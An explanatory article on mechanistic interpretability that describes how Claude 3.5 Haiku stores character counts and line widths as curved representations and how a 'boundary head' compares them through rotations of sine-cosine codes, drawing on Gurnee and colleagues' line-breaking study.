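# How attention heads compare two quantities by aligning curved representations

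## The line-breaking task and how a model stores a count as a curve

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The model represents each piece as a vector, a long list of numbers, and components called attention heads determine how much each earlier vector contributes to the current one. Researchers have found that a quantity, such as the number of characters on a line, can correspond to a position along a curve in the space of these vectors. An attention head can compare two quantities on two such curves by mapping one curve onto the other at a fixed offset, so that it responds most strongly when the quantities differ by a particular amount. The best-documented example is line breaking, the placement of line ends in text of a fixed width.

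Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced this behaviour inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models from Anthropic, where they work. An archival version with the same title and findings (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) followed in January 2026. The model's full identifier carries the date 22 October 2024, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as 19 February 2026, so the measurements below do not describe the models now in use.

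Fixed-width text is common in language models' training data, such as source code, email archives, chat logs, scanned articles and court rulings. Each line ends at the last word that fits within a set maximum length. To predict such text well, a model also has to predict where the lines end. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each replaced by an integer. The integers don't include character counts, and the input has no right-hand margin.

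The study's running example is a sentence about engineers choosing a metal. Its third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the obvious next word is "aluminum". Lines are limited to 50 characters. The unfinished line has 42, which leaves eight, but a space plus "aluminum" takes nine, so the correct next token is a newline. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which takes four characters with its space and fits on the line.

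The prompt does not include the limit of 50 characters. Each earlier newline gives only a range for it, because the last word on the line fit and the first word of the next line would not have. The first line of the aluminum prompt has 49 characters, and adding a space and the next word, "the", would have made 53, so this line alone is compatible with any limit from 49 to 52. That range includes 51, at which "aluminum" would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how well the model combines these ranges and focus on how it uses the lengths of the preceding lines as an approximate guide to the limit.

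To place a newline correctly, the model must compute several quantities that its input does not contain. The character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the current token. The line width is the length of an earlier line. The model must subtract the count from the width to get the characters remaining, then compare that with the length of the word it is about to produce. To test this systematically, the researchers stripped the newlines from a corpus of varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. At each width, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Some errors are unavoidable, because a model that tracks length perfectly can still predict the wrong next word.

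### Attention scores, features and probes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplies most of the vocabulary for describing what happens inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer holds one vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Two types of component write to it: attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and small networks called MLPs, which work on a single position at a time.

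An attention head does its work in two parts. It multiplies the residual-stream vector at the current token, $x_i$, by a matrix of query weights $W_Q$, which gives the query. It multiplies the vector at each earlier token, $x_j$, by a matrix of key weights $W_K$, which gives that token's key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

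A head's QK matrix, $W_{QK}$, takes two residual-stream vectors and produces a single score, and the head can register the relation between two tokens only through that score. If one vector is fixed, the score is a linear function of the other, so the head cannot subtract one stored count from another and test the result. It can only stretch, rotate and project the vectors and then take a dot product, so its ability to compare counts depends heavily on how they are arranged in space.

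The softmax function then turns the scores for all available tokens into attention weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A token whose score is three points higher than another's gets about twenty times the attention. The OV circuit, which is the product of the head's value and output weights, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to into the residual stream of the current token. Researchers can study it separately from the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends.

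A residual stream holds a lot of information at once, and its individual coordinates mean little on their own. Researchers usually interpret it with a sparse dictionary, a second model that learns to rewrite each activation (a residual-stream vector or another internal vector) as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Each feature is a direction in activation space that is active on some recognisable kind of input. Its encoder computes how strongly it is present, and its decoder, the direction itself, adds it back into the sum. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary whose features can extend over several layers. The line-breaking study used a crosscoder with ten million features.

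Unlike dictionary learning, training a probe requires labels. The researcher picks a quantity, labels a set of activations with its true value, and fits a simple regression or classifier that predicts the value from the activation. The probe's weights then give a direction for the quantity, or one direction per value. Researchers can only probe for quantities they think of. Gurnee and colleagues at first used only probes and interventions, and made little progress because they were probing for blends of quantities that the model stores separately, such as current position and line width. They learned from the features which quantities to look for.

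### One quantity in six dimensions

The simplest way to store a count would be along a straight line, with the activation moving a fixed step in one direction for each character. A linear regression from the residual stream to the count can test this. On activations taken after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0), the regression reaches an R² of 0.985, so its predictions account for 98.5% of the variance in the true count.

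A regression of this kind can fit well even when the points lie on a curve. If we space points evenly around half a circle and predict each point's angle from its two coordinates, the best linear fit has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. (The near match with the value for Haiku is a coincidence.) A good fit only requires some direction in which the curve advances more or less steadily, and the curve's shape in the other directions doesn't matter.

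*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of the point. It considers representations whose coordinates are sine and cosine waves of the underlying quantity, where the slower waves have larger amplitudes. A linear probe can add up these waves to approximate the quantity, as in a truncated Fourier series. For a single quantity, the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of coordinates available. The proof concerns word embeddings, vectors learned from how often words occur together, rather than character counts in Haiku. But it does show that a linear probe can read a quantity nearly perfectly from a rippling curve.

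As a quantity varies, the activations that represent it move along a curve or surface called a representation manifold. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) formalize this in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat the possible values of a quantity as a space with distances between its points, and assume that a continuous, one-to-one map takes each value to a direction in activation space. The representation therefore has the same topology as the quantity. Values on an interval, such as counts from 1 to 150, give a curve with two ends that never crosses itself, while dates of the year give a closed loop.

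The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of values needed to locate a point on it, which is one for a count. This differs from the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold, which is the number of independent directions the curve bends through. A coiled spring, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans three dimensions.

There are two arguments for storing a count along a curve rather than a straight line. The first, from Modell and colleagues, concerns what later layers can compute. If a layer only has to read off the value *z* by a linear projection, a gentle arc in two dimensions is enough. If it should also be able to read off *z*², *z*³ and so on up to the power *p*, their construction uses a curve in *p* + 2 dimensions. The extra dimensions let later linear maps compute more functions of *z*. The second argument, from Gurnee and colleagues, concerns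 resolution. If 150 distinguishable counts lay on a single ray, the vector for 150 would be vastly longer than the vector for 1, and a transformer's normalisation steps discard most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this problem but use up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a handful of dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts different enough to tell apart.

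The measurements fit this picture. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with that count. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six components hold 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages trace a helix-like path in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The 95% figure describes the shape of this curve. It doesn't measure how much of the model's activity is devoted to counting, because averaging cancels both the noise in individual tokens and everything else the residual stream holds.

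The dictionary gives a second description of the same curve. On "called", the last word of the aluminum prompt, two features were active that seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55 and of 45 to 65. (These ranges are approximate, since the true count, 42, lies slightly outside the second.) A search for similar features found ten with smooth, overlapping ranges. At most counts two are active together, and as the count rises, one weakens while the next strengthens. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks at the features' own directions. Interpolating between ten directions is therefore enough to approximate the curve's 150 points.

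They also trained a logistic probe with 150 classes, one for each count. After layer 1, its root mean squared error is 5 characters. The regression's error would be similar if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, since the 1.5% of variance it leaves unexplained would then mean a typical error of just over five characters. Six components explain 82% of the variance among the 150 probe directions, somewhat less than for the averages.

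The five-character error is an average over all counts, measured at an early layer. The estimate is less precise at high counts than at 42, and later layers sharpen the representation, so the average error doesn't rule out detecting that "aluminum" overshoots by one character. A newline probability of 0.79 is also what one might expect from a model whose estimate is good but uncertain.

Much of the imprecision probably comes from how the model estimates the count. Tokens aren't labeled with their position in the line, so heads in the first layer (layer 0) have to estimate it. Each of these heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output amounts to that number times the average token length, about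 four characters, with a correction when the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Removing the count and replacing it

A curve that appears in averages might not affect what the model does, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for an effect in two ways.

They ablated the count at one early layer by setting to zero the part of the activation that lies in the subspace of the leading principal components. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace of the same dimension. They measured the damage by the loss, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the actual next token, and recorded it separately for newlines and for all other tokens. Deleting the count subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline.

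That is good evidence that line breaking depends on this subspace. The researchers raise a common concern with such experiments, that a subspace can hold many unrelated features in superposition (overlapping directions that are rarely active at the same moment) and deleting it deletes them all. They think the risk is smaller here because the count is active on almost every token, which leaves little room for anything else in the same directions. The deletion did little damage on ordinary tokens, which supports their view. It can't show whether position along the curve matters, since it removes every position at once.

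The second test, a form of what researchers call patching, deals with exactly that. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for some other count *c*:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c}$$

They varied *c* across the range of counts and observed the model's prediction. For each value, they intervened on the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, setting the count on the earlier token, "also", six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. They did this once with the full average vectors and once with only their projections onto the six-dimensional subspace. The six-dimensional version was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

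This is stronger evidence than the ablation because the averages come from thousands of unrelated contexts, yet one of them still works as a count when inserted into a sentence about aluminum. Later parts of the model evidently use the activation's position on the curve, and six dimensions carry enough of that information to change the outcome. However, the detailed sweep covers a single prompt and moves the activation only to points on the curve, so it doesn't show how the model would treat points beside it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports a similar result for colour and temperature, where moving activations along the curves changed a model's descriptions smoothly and predictably.

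### Ringing and widening ranges

The cosine similarity between any two of the 150 average vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is wider. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again, which produces faint stripes on either side of the diagonal in a chart of all pairs. The probe directions and the features' decoders show the same stripes. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the ripples that appear in signal processing when a sharp peak loses its high frequencies. It is a side effect of the curve and will reappear in the attention scores.

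The comparison with signal processing is almost literal. Suppose the vector for each count should be similar to the vectors for nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions but impossible in five or six, so the model has to use the closest approximation. The mathematics is simplest if the values lie on a circle, because a circle has no end points. The table of desired similarities then depends only on the distance between two values, its principal components are sine and cosine waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves and drops the others.

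A small case shows the effect. Keep five dimensions, one constant and a sine and cosine pair at each of the two lowest frequencies, all with equal weight. The similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is then

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

The similarity is 1 at θ = 0. It falls to zero at 72 degrees and to a minimum of −0.25 near 104 degrees, then rises through zero at 144 degrees to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Two values as far apart as possible are therefore more alike than two that are moderately far apart. Having only two frequencies is enough to explain this, because they cannot add up to a single narrow peak on a flat background.

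The researchers also obtained ringing without any Fourier analysis. They simulated 100 points on a hypersphere in six dimensions, each of which attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippling closed curve, and the chart of their similarities had two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions bent the curve more sharply and strengthened the ringing. In Haiku, the similarity between counts likewise becomes more sharply peaked from layer 0 to layer 3, and the secondary rings grow higher. Ringing thus appears to result from fine resolution in a small space, so it is not evidence that the model treats, say, counts 30 and 90 as related.

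Karkada and colleagues derive the same shape from how often words occur together. They show that, for months and historical years, if this frequency depends only on the interval between two words, the learned vectors vary as waves along each principal component. The slowest waves give the overall loop or arc, and the faster ones give the ripples. This explanation does not transfer directly to character counts, because a count is not a word and has no co-occurrence statistics. The packing argument needs no such statistics, but it is incomplete. Packing alone yields many different bent curves, and a linear map can slide only some of them along themselves, as a comparison at a fixed offset requires.

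Unlike the circular model, the real curve also has uneven resolution. Features for low counts respond to narrow ranges, and features for higher counts respond to progressively wider ones. The probes show the same widening. The model therefore locates the tenth character of a line more precisely than the hundredth. Humans and other animals also perceive small numbers more precisely, so they can tell 8 objects from 9 more easily than 48 from 49.

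Gurnee and colleagues found features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, in three dictionaries of different sizes, which is evidence against the pattern being an artefact of the dictionary. They conjecture that the start of the line acts as an anchor for the spacing of the features. Accumulated error probably also contributes to the widening, though they do not test this. The model builds the count from rough estimates of token lengths, and errors in a sum tend to grow with the number of terms.

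Some features depend on line width as well as character count. Among the features active from about 20 to 45 characters, one responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on long lines, and a third is most active when the end of the line is close. Treating all of them as measures of position alone would miss the information some carry about width.

### The width of the line

The model compares the count with the line width. Features on newline tokens respond to the length of the line that the newline ends, and they divide the possible widths into overlapping ranges, as the count features do for position. The researchers trained a separate set of 150 probes on the newline tokens, one for each value of line width. They had not expected the width to appear only there, which was another reason their early probing failed.

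The model seems to compute the line width much as it computes the character count, by adding up token lengths between one newline and the next, although partly with different heads. The usual method relies on the last newline as a default target for attention, so it presumably needs adjustment when the current token is a newline. How the model combines several earlier lines into one limit is unknown. It might use the longest line so far or an average that favours recent lines, and Gurnee and colleagues did not try to determine which.

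At the word "called", the count of 42 is in the residual stream of the current token, while the widths of the earlier lines are in the residual streams of the newlines that ended them, dozens of characters back. Only an attention head can bring these quantities together, and it can compare them only through the dot product of a query and a key.

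## When a linear map can slide a curve along itself

Let $i$ be the character count at the current token and $k$ the line width on an earlier newline. (In the earlier formula for the attention score, $i$ numbered a token; from here on it is a count.) As the count varies, its vector follows a curve $u(i)$, and the vector for the width follows a curve $v(k)$. The score for a pair is

$$s(i,k) = u(i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v(k)$$

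For a head to detect the approaching end of a line, this score must be high when $k - i$ is close to some offset $d$, say seven characters, and lower otherwise. One fixed matrix must do this for a count of 42 and a width of 49, for 92 and 99, and for every other such pair. Because the score is linear in each vector, whether one matrix can do this depends largely on the shapes of the two curves.

### What a straight line allows

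Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code would fail here. Linear operations can only scale and shift a single number, so comparing count and width would amount to multiplying them, and the product grows with no natural threshold. This is right for a bare product. A count of 42 and a width of 50 multiply to 2,100, as do a count of 20 and a width of 105, but the first line has eight characters left and the second has 85.

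The argument needs a qualification that the paper does not make but that follows from the formula for the score. Suppose each vector also has a constant component, a direction in which its value does not depend on the count. The query can then be $(i, 1)$ and the key $(1, -k)$, and their dot product is

$$i\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-k) = i - k$$

This is the negative of the number of characters remaining. It rises by one with each character, whatever the width, and the softmax turns it into a usable threshold. If the only other token available to the head has a fixed score of −8, the newline gets 12% of the attention when ten characters remain, half when eight remain and 88% when six remain. However, the 1 in the key has to be specific to newlines. If every token's key had it, $i$ would add the same amount to every score and cancel in the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores.

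So a count on a straight line does allow a comparison, provided the query and key have two dimensions each. What it does not allow is a peak at a chosen difference. Fix the newline and let the line fill up. The key $\kappa$ stays the same while the query moves along a straight line $a + ib$, and the score is

$$(a + ib)\cdot\kappa = a\cdot\kappa + i\,(b\cdot\kappa)$$

As $i$ grows, this expression rises, falls or stays level, so it cannot rise to a maximum when seven characters remain and then fall. A head with such a score could signal that a line is nearly full, but the query curve must bend for a head to respond only to an intermediate range of characters remaining.

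The same reasoning applies to the key if the count is fixed and the head has to pick out one width among several newlines. The two requirements are separate, as the score $2k(i+d) - k^2$ shows. Here the query, $(i+d,\ 1)$, moves along a straight line, while the key, $(2k,\ -k^2)$, follows a parabola. For a fixed count, the score is highest at $k = i + d$, so the head picks the right newline, but for a fixed width the score keeps rising with the count. In most fixed-width text, the earlier lines have similar widths and the count changes from token to token, so the bend in the query curve matters more.

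Normalisation rescales the activation to a standard length before a head computes its query, which turns a straight line that misses the origin into an arc on a sphere. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this arc covers at most half a circle (π radians), however long the line is, as part of their argument that a straight line gives too little resolution. Suppose the line passes closest to the origin at count 75, at a distance equal to 75 one-character steps. The counts from 1 to 150 then cover about 90 degrees, and the vectors for 75 and 85 have a cosine similarity of 0.991. A head could get a peak from this arc, but the peak would be so flat that an error of ten characters would hardly lower the score. In a real residual stream, much of a vector's length comes from information unrelated to the count, so the arc would be even shorter.

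### An offset from a rotation

A circle is the simplest curve that gives a peak at a fixed difference. Place count $i$ at the angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$:

$$u(i) = (\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i), \qquad v(k) = (\cos\omega k,\ \sin\omega k)$$

Let $R_d$ be the rotation through the angle $\omega d$. It moves every count forward by $d$ places, so $R_d\,u(i) = u(i+d)$. If the head rotates the count in this way and leaves the width alone, the score is

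$$\big(R_d\,u(i)\big)\cdot v(k) = \cos\omega(i+d)\cos\omega k + \sin\omega(i+d)\sin\omega k = \cos\omega(k-i-d)$$

The score now depends only on the difference between the count and the width. At every width, it reaches its maximum of 1 when $k - i = d$.

A single circle gives a broad peak. To sharpen it, the code can use several circles, each in its own plane and with its own frequency $\omega_m$:

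$$u(i) = \big(\sqrt{a_1}\cos\omega_1 i,\ \sqrt{a_1}\sin\omega_1 i,\ \sqrt{a_2}\cos\omega_2 i,\ \sqrt{a_2}\sin\omega_2 i,\ \dots\big)$$

The width has the same form, and $R_d$ now turns the plane of each frequency through its own angle $\omega_m d$. The terms for the separate planes add up to

$$s(i,k) = \sum_m a_m \cos\omega_m(k-i-d)$$

At $k - i = d$, every cosine equals 1. Away from that point, the waves fall out of phase and partly cancel. Three frequencies take up six dimensions, and six dimensions also hold most of the variance in Haiku's count curve.

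The count and the width don't need to occupy the same directions in the residual stream. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the count's coordinates, and let the columns of $V$ do the same for the width. The QK matrix

$$W_{QK} = U R_d^{\top} V^{\top}$$

then reads out both sets of coordinates, rotates one and takes the dot product. Anything in directions perpendicular to these columns has no effect on the score.

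Suppose the circle is 200 characters long, so that counts of 1 and 150 are not neighbours, and use three equally weighted frequencies that complete one, two and three turns over that length. The error is the amount by which the characters remaining differ from the head's offset, $k - i - d$. These scores come from the formula and are not measurements on Haiku:

| Error in characters | Three frequencies | Lowest frequency alone |
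|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 40 | −0.44 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.02 | −0.59 |

With three frequencies, the score reaches zero at an error of 25 characters, compared with 50 for the lowest frequency alone. The softmax amplifies this difference. If the head multiplies all scores by ten, a newline with exactly the right width gets about nine times as much attention as one that is ten characters off. With the lowest frequency alone, the ratio is only 1.6. The score's dip at an error of 40 and partial recovery at 70 are the ringing already seen in the similarities between counts. The recovery does no harm at this scale, because a newline with an error of 70 gets less than 1/18,000 of the attention an exact match gets.

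The example also shows how much curvature improves resolution. If no vector is longer than 1, neighbouring counts from 1 to 150 are 0.013 apart on a straight line centred on the origin, 0.031 apart on the single circle, and 0.068 apart with three frequencies. That last spacing is about five times the spacing on the line, so the same amount of noise causes much less confusion between neighbouring counts.

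Equal weights are convenient, but a learned code may have unequal ones. In Karkada and colleagues' theory of word embeddings, the squared amplitude of a fast wave is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its frequency. With weights in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/9, scaled to sum to 1, the score would be 0.90 at an error of ten characters and 0.63 at an error of twenty. The head's matrix could restore a sharp peak by stretching the planes of the faster waves, but this would also stretch the noise in those planes.

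### The Fourier construction

The rotation works because every coordinate is a wave and every sine is paired with a cosine of the same frequency. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues show that a code of this kind follows from requiring the similarity between two values to depend only on the distance between them.

They start from the table $X$ of desired similarities for $n$ points on a circle, which also accounts for ringing. $X$ is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted cyclically by one place. The columns of the square root of $X$ are $n$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ in $n$ dimensions whose dot products are exactly the entries of $X$.

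With this many dimensions, a linear map can easily slide the curve along itself. Let $\rho$ be the linear map that sends each coordinate axis to the next, and the last back to the first. Because of the regular pattern in $X$, $\rho$ sends each $v_i$ to $v_{i+1}$.

The model has far fewer dimensions. Let $\pi_r$ be the projection that shortens the vectors to $r$ dimensions by keeping only the $r$ eigenvectors of $X$ with the largest eigenvalues. Moving the rows and columns of $X$ one place along together leaves $X$ unchanged, so $\rho$ maps the space of eigenvectors for each eigenvalue to itself. Sliding and projecting then give the same result in either order:

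$$\rho\,(\pi_r v_i) = \pi_r\,(\rho\, v_i) = \pi_r v_{i+1}$$

A linear map on the small space therefore still takes each shortened vector to the next, and applying it $d$ times gives an offset of $d$. The eigenvectors are the sine and cosine waves, and the map rotates the plane of each sine-cosine pair. This is the multi-frequency code again, and its weights $a_m$ are the Fourier coefficients of the desired similarity.

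The projection must keep or drop the sine and cosine of each frequency as a pair. The two have the same eigenvalue, and if the projection keeps only one of them, it no longer commutes with the slide. The paper's five-dimensional example meets this condition because it consists of a constant and two complete pairs. A six-dimensional version would have to leave out the constant to fit three pairs.

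Character counts also have two ends, unlike points on a circle. Karkada and colleagues derived the geometry for words on an open line, such as historical years, assuming that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance. The coordinates are still waves, but sines and cosines alternate, each at its own frequency, and the frequencies are not whole multiples of the lowest one. That causes a problem for sliding, because

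$$\sin\omega(t+d) = \cos\omega d\,\sin\omega t + \sin\omega d\,\cos\omega t$$

A linear map can shift a sine only if the coordinates also include the cosine of the same frequency. On an open line, the leading coordinates do not include it, so their curve does not slide exactly along itself. One fix is to treat the counts as part of a longer circle, as in the numerical example. The paired waves then slide exactly, but they are not quite the most efficient coordinates for the values that occur.

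Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. If this applies to the layer 2 averages, where the first six principal components explain 95% of the variance, six Fourier components explain at least about 85%. The researchers consider this a close fit, given that a Fourier code has uniform resolution and Haiku's curve does not.

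The comparison supports the wave description but does not test sliding directly. A more direct test would fit one linear map from the average vector for each count to the average vector for the count $d$ higher, then measure its error on counts left out of the fit. The paper's main evidence for sliding is how the attention heads transform the curve.

### Why most bent curves do not slide

Suppose the 150 points of a curve span six dimensions, with the first six pointing in independent directions. A linear map on these six dimensions is completely determined by where it sends those six points. If the map is to move every count up by one, the other 143 points that have a successor must therefore land in the right place without any further adjustment.

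They will do so only if the curve follows a strict rule. Write the seventh point as a weighted sum of the first six:

$$x_7 = c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_6 x_6$$

A linear map preserves weighted sums. Suppose it moves every point on a curve one place along, and the seventh point is a weighted sum of the first six. Then the eighth point must be the same weighted sum of points two to seven, and so on to the end of the curve. A curve can be smooth and sharply bent without meeting this condition. Gurnee and colleagues note that a linear map generally can't slide the curves from their simulation of points packed on a sphere along themselves, although those curves show the same ringing as Haiku's. So ringing alone doesn't show that a head could compare two counts at a fixed offset.

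The rule is a linear recurrence with constant coefficients, and its solutions are all known. If a smooth curve can slide along itself by any amount, its coordinates are waves, exponentials, polynomials, or sums and products of these. If every vector on the curve also has the same length, only waves and constants remain. Waves therefore suit a model that has to keep its vectors at similar lengths.

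A single head with a single offset needs only a linear map from the count curve to the width curve that takes count $i$ to width $i + d$, and two oddly shaped curves could match in that way. When several heads with different offsets read the same two curves, as they do in Haiku, a linear map must also be able to slide the width curve along itself. Suppose one head's map takes $u(i)$ to $v(i+5)$ and another's takes it to $v(i+12)$. If the maps are invertible, undoing the first and applying the second moves the width curve seven places along itself.

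Symmetry in the training data could produce such a curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result of Karkada and colleagues from distances on a line or grid to symmetry groups in general. If word co-occurrence stays the same under a group of transformations, the learned embeddings consist of matrix elements of the group's irreducible representations, the basic ways the group can act by linear maps. These matrix elements are sine and cosine waves for a cycle such as the months, and spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on a sphere, for positions in the night sky. In each case, the symmetry of the data acts on the embeddings as a linear map. Like the earlier result, this one concerns word embeddings, so it makes a slide in Haiku more plausible but does not explain it.

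There is also evidence that ordinary training can find the matrix that performs a slide. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied attention-only transformers with sinusoidal position vectors added to their inputs. In their theory, a matrix $M$ maps each position's vector to that of the position before it, so $M^j$ shifts positions by $j$. When they trained a two-layer model to complete pairs of tokens seen earlier in the context, the first layer's QK matrix moved towards a multiple of $M$, which makes the head attend to the previous token. The theory assumes that the position vectors are all perpendicular. This is the easy case, because each value has its own dimension and a linear map can rearrange the values in any order. For 150 counts in six dimensions, whether a slide exists depends on the shape of the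 curve.

### Rotations, shears and uneven spacing

Strictly speaking, a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. Gurnee and colleagues use "rotate" and "twist" more loosely to describe what heads do to a curve. A head's query and key weights can also stretch, compress and discard directions, and they carry the count and the width into a shared space from different parts of the residual stream. In this looser sense, a head rotates the count curve if its weights align each count with a width a fixed distance further on. The Fourier code is the special case in which a strict rotation produces this alignment.

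The parabola $(1, t, t^2)$ shows that a curve can slide without any rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ d&1&0\\ d^2&2d&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ t\\ t^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ t+d\\ (t+d)^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is a shear, which shifts some coordinates in proportion to others and does not preserve lengths. This curve also gives a peak at a chosen difference. With $(1,\ i+d,\ (i+d)^2)$ as the query and $(-k^2,\ 2k,\ -1)$ as the key, the score is

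$$-k^2 + 2k(i+d) - (i+d)^2 = -(k-i-d)^2$$

With a parabola, the attention score is highest at $k - i = d$ for every width and falls away on both sides without ringing. A comparison at a fixed offset therefore needs a suitable curve, which doesn't have to be a circle. The parabola's drawback is that its vectors differ greatly in length, since the last coordinate is 1 at a count of 1 and 22,500 at a count of 150. Rescaling the coordinates only reduces the difference, and normalising the vectors would distort the spacing that makes the slide exact. Over a limited range, a few slow waves can look much like a low-degree polynomial, so Haiku's good Fourier fit doesn't rule out other descriptions of its curve.

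A head with the quadratic score has two settings, the offset and the sharpness of the peak. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes attention heads for images with the same two controls. Each head has a centre of attention, a chosen displacement from the current pixel, and a locality strength, which determines how tightly attention concentrates around that centre. Those heads receive the displacement between two pixels directly, whereas a head that compares character counts must get the difference from two separately stored values.

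*Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rotations from shears in schemes for building token positions into attention. In one family, moving $n$ positions along applies the rotation $\exp(n\omega L)$, where the matrix $L$ generates a turn in a single plane. The other family uses unipotent maps, whose eigenvalues are all 1. These include the shears above, and they add a bias to the attention score. One special case, ALiBi, lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. The straight-line score $i - k$ also belongs to this second family, because a shear slides the line $(1, t)$ along itself. *PJ-RoPE* (2026) focuses on mixed maps that do not separate into independent rotations, for which the coordinates can be waves multiplied by powers of the position.

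A learned code can also combine the two kinds. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted what they call a generalised helix, which has one coordinate proportional to the number and four sine and cosine pairs with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding a fixed amount to the number rotates each pair and shifts the linear coordinate. A linear map needs a shear and a constant component to produce that shift.

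To test whether GPT-J uses the helix for addition, researchers ran it on a problem with one number changed, then replaced that number's activation with the helix fit for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer (its score before the softmax) by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original activation and 6.13 for a reconstruction from the same number of principal components. The helix thus captures most of what the model uses for addition. However, the attention heads mainly move the numbers to the last token, and MLPs do most of the adding, so the experiment does not show a head comparing two numbers. The helix is also a limited description of numbers, because GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, where three-digit numbers begin. A linear map that slides numbers along the helix up to 99 would therefore not work for the step to 100.

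Haiku's count curve has no reported break of this kind, but its spacing is uneven. Features cover wider ranges as the count grows, so a one-character step moves a shorter distance along the curve at high counts than at low ones. A strict rotation preserves distances, so it cannot map the step from 10 to 11 exactly onto the shorter step from 110 to 111, and even a slide by a few characters would be slightly wrong everywhere.

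Suppose, as an extreme case, that the angle on a circle grew with the logarithm of the count. Rotating by a fixed angle would then add a constant to the logarithm, which multiplies the count by a constant. A rotation that paired a count of 50 with a width of 55 would pair a count of 100 with a width of 110, so the offset would double from five characters to ten. If Haiku's spacing is between even and logarithmic, a head that only rotated the curve would have an offset that grows more slowly than the count. The QK matrix can also stretch and shear the curve, which may correct part of this drift. Unless it corrects all of the drift, the offset of a head in Haiku is an average over different line widths.

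## The boundary head: matching a count to a slightly larger width

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head whose weights line up the two curves at an offset. They call it a boundary head because it attends to an earlier newline when the current line is almost as long as the line that newline ended. They found the head by tracing back from features that respond near the end of a line, and only then examined its weights. The alignment is therefore less likely to be due to chance than if they had searched all the model's heads and picked the best match.

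### Passing the probes through the head

The measurement uses the weights of the 150 count probes and the 150 width probes. Call the weight vector for count $i$ $p_i$ and the one for width $k$ $r_k$. The researchers multiplied every count probe by the head's query weights and every width probe by its key weights. This puts all 300 vectors into the smaller space in which the head takes its dot products. They then computed the cosine similarity of each of the 22,500 pairs:

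$$c(i,k) = \frac{(W_Q\,p_i)\cdot(W_K\,r_k)}{\lVert W_Q\,p_i\rVert\;\lVert W_K\,r_k\rVert}$$

The numerator is the attention score formula with probe weights in place of activations, and the denominator removes the effect of vector length. The same charts for the untransformed probes and for a random head in the same layer provide a comparison.

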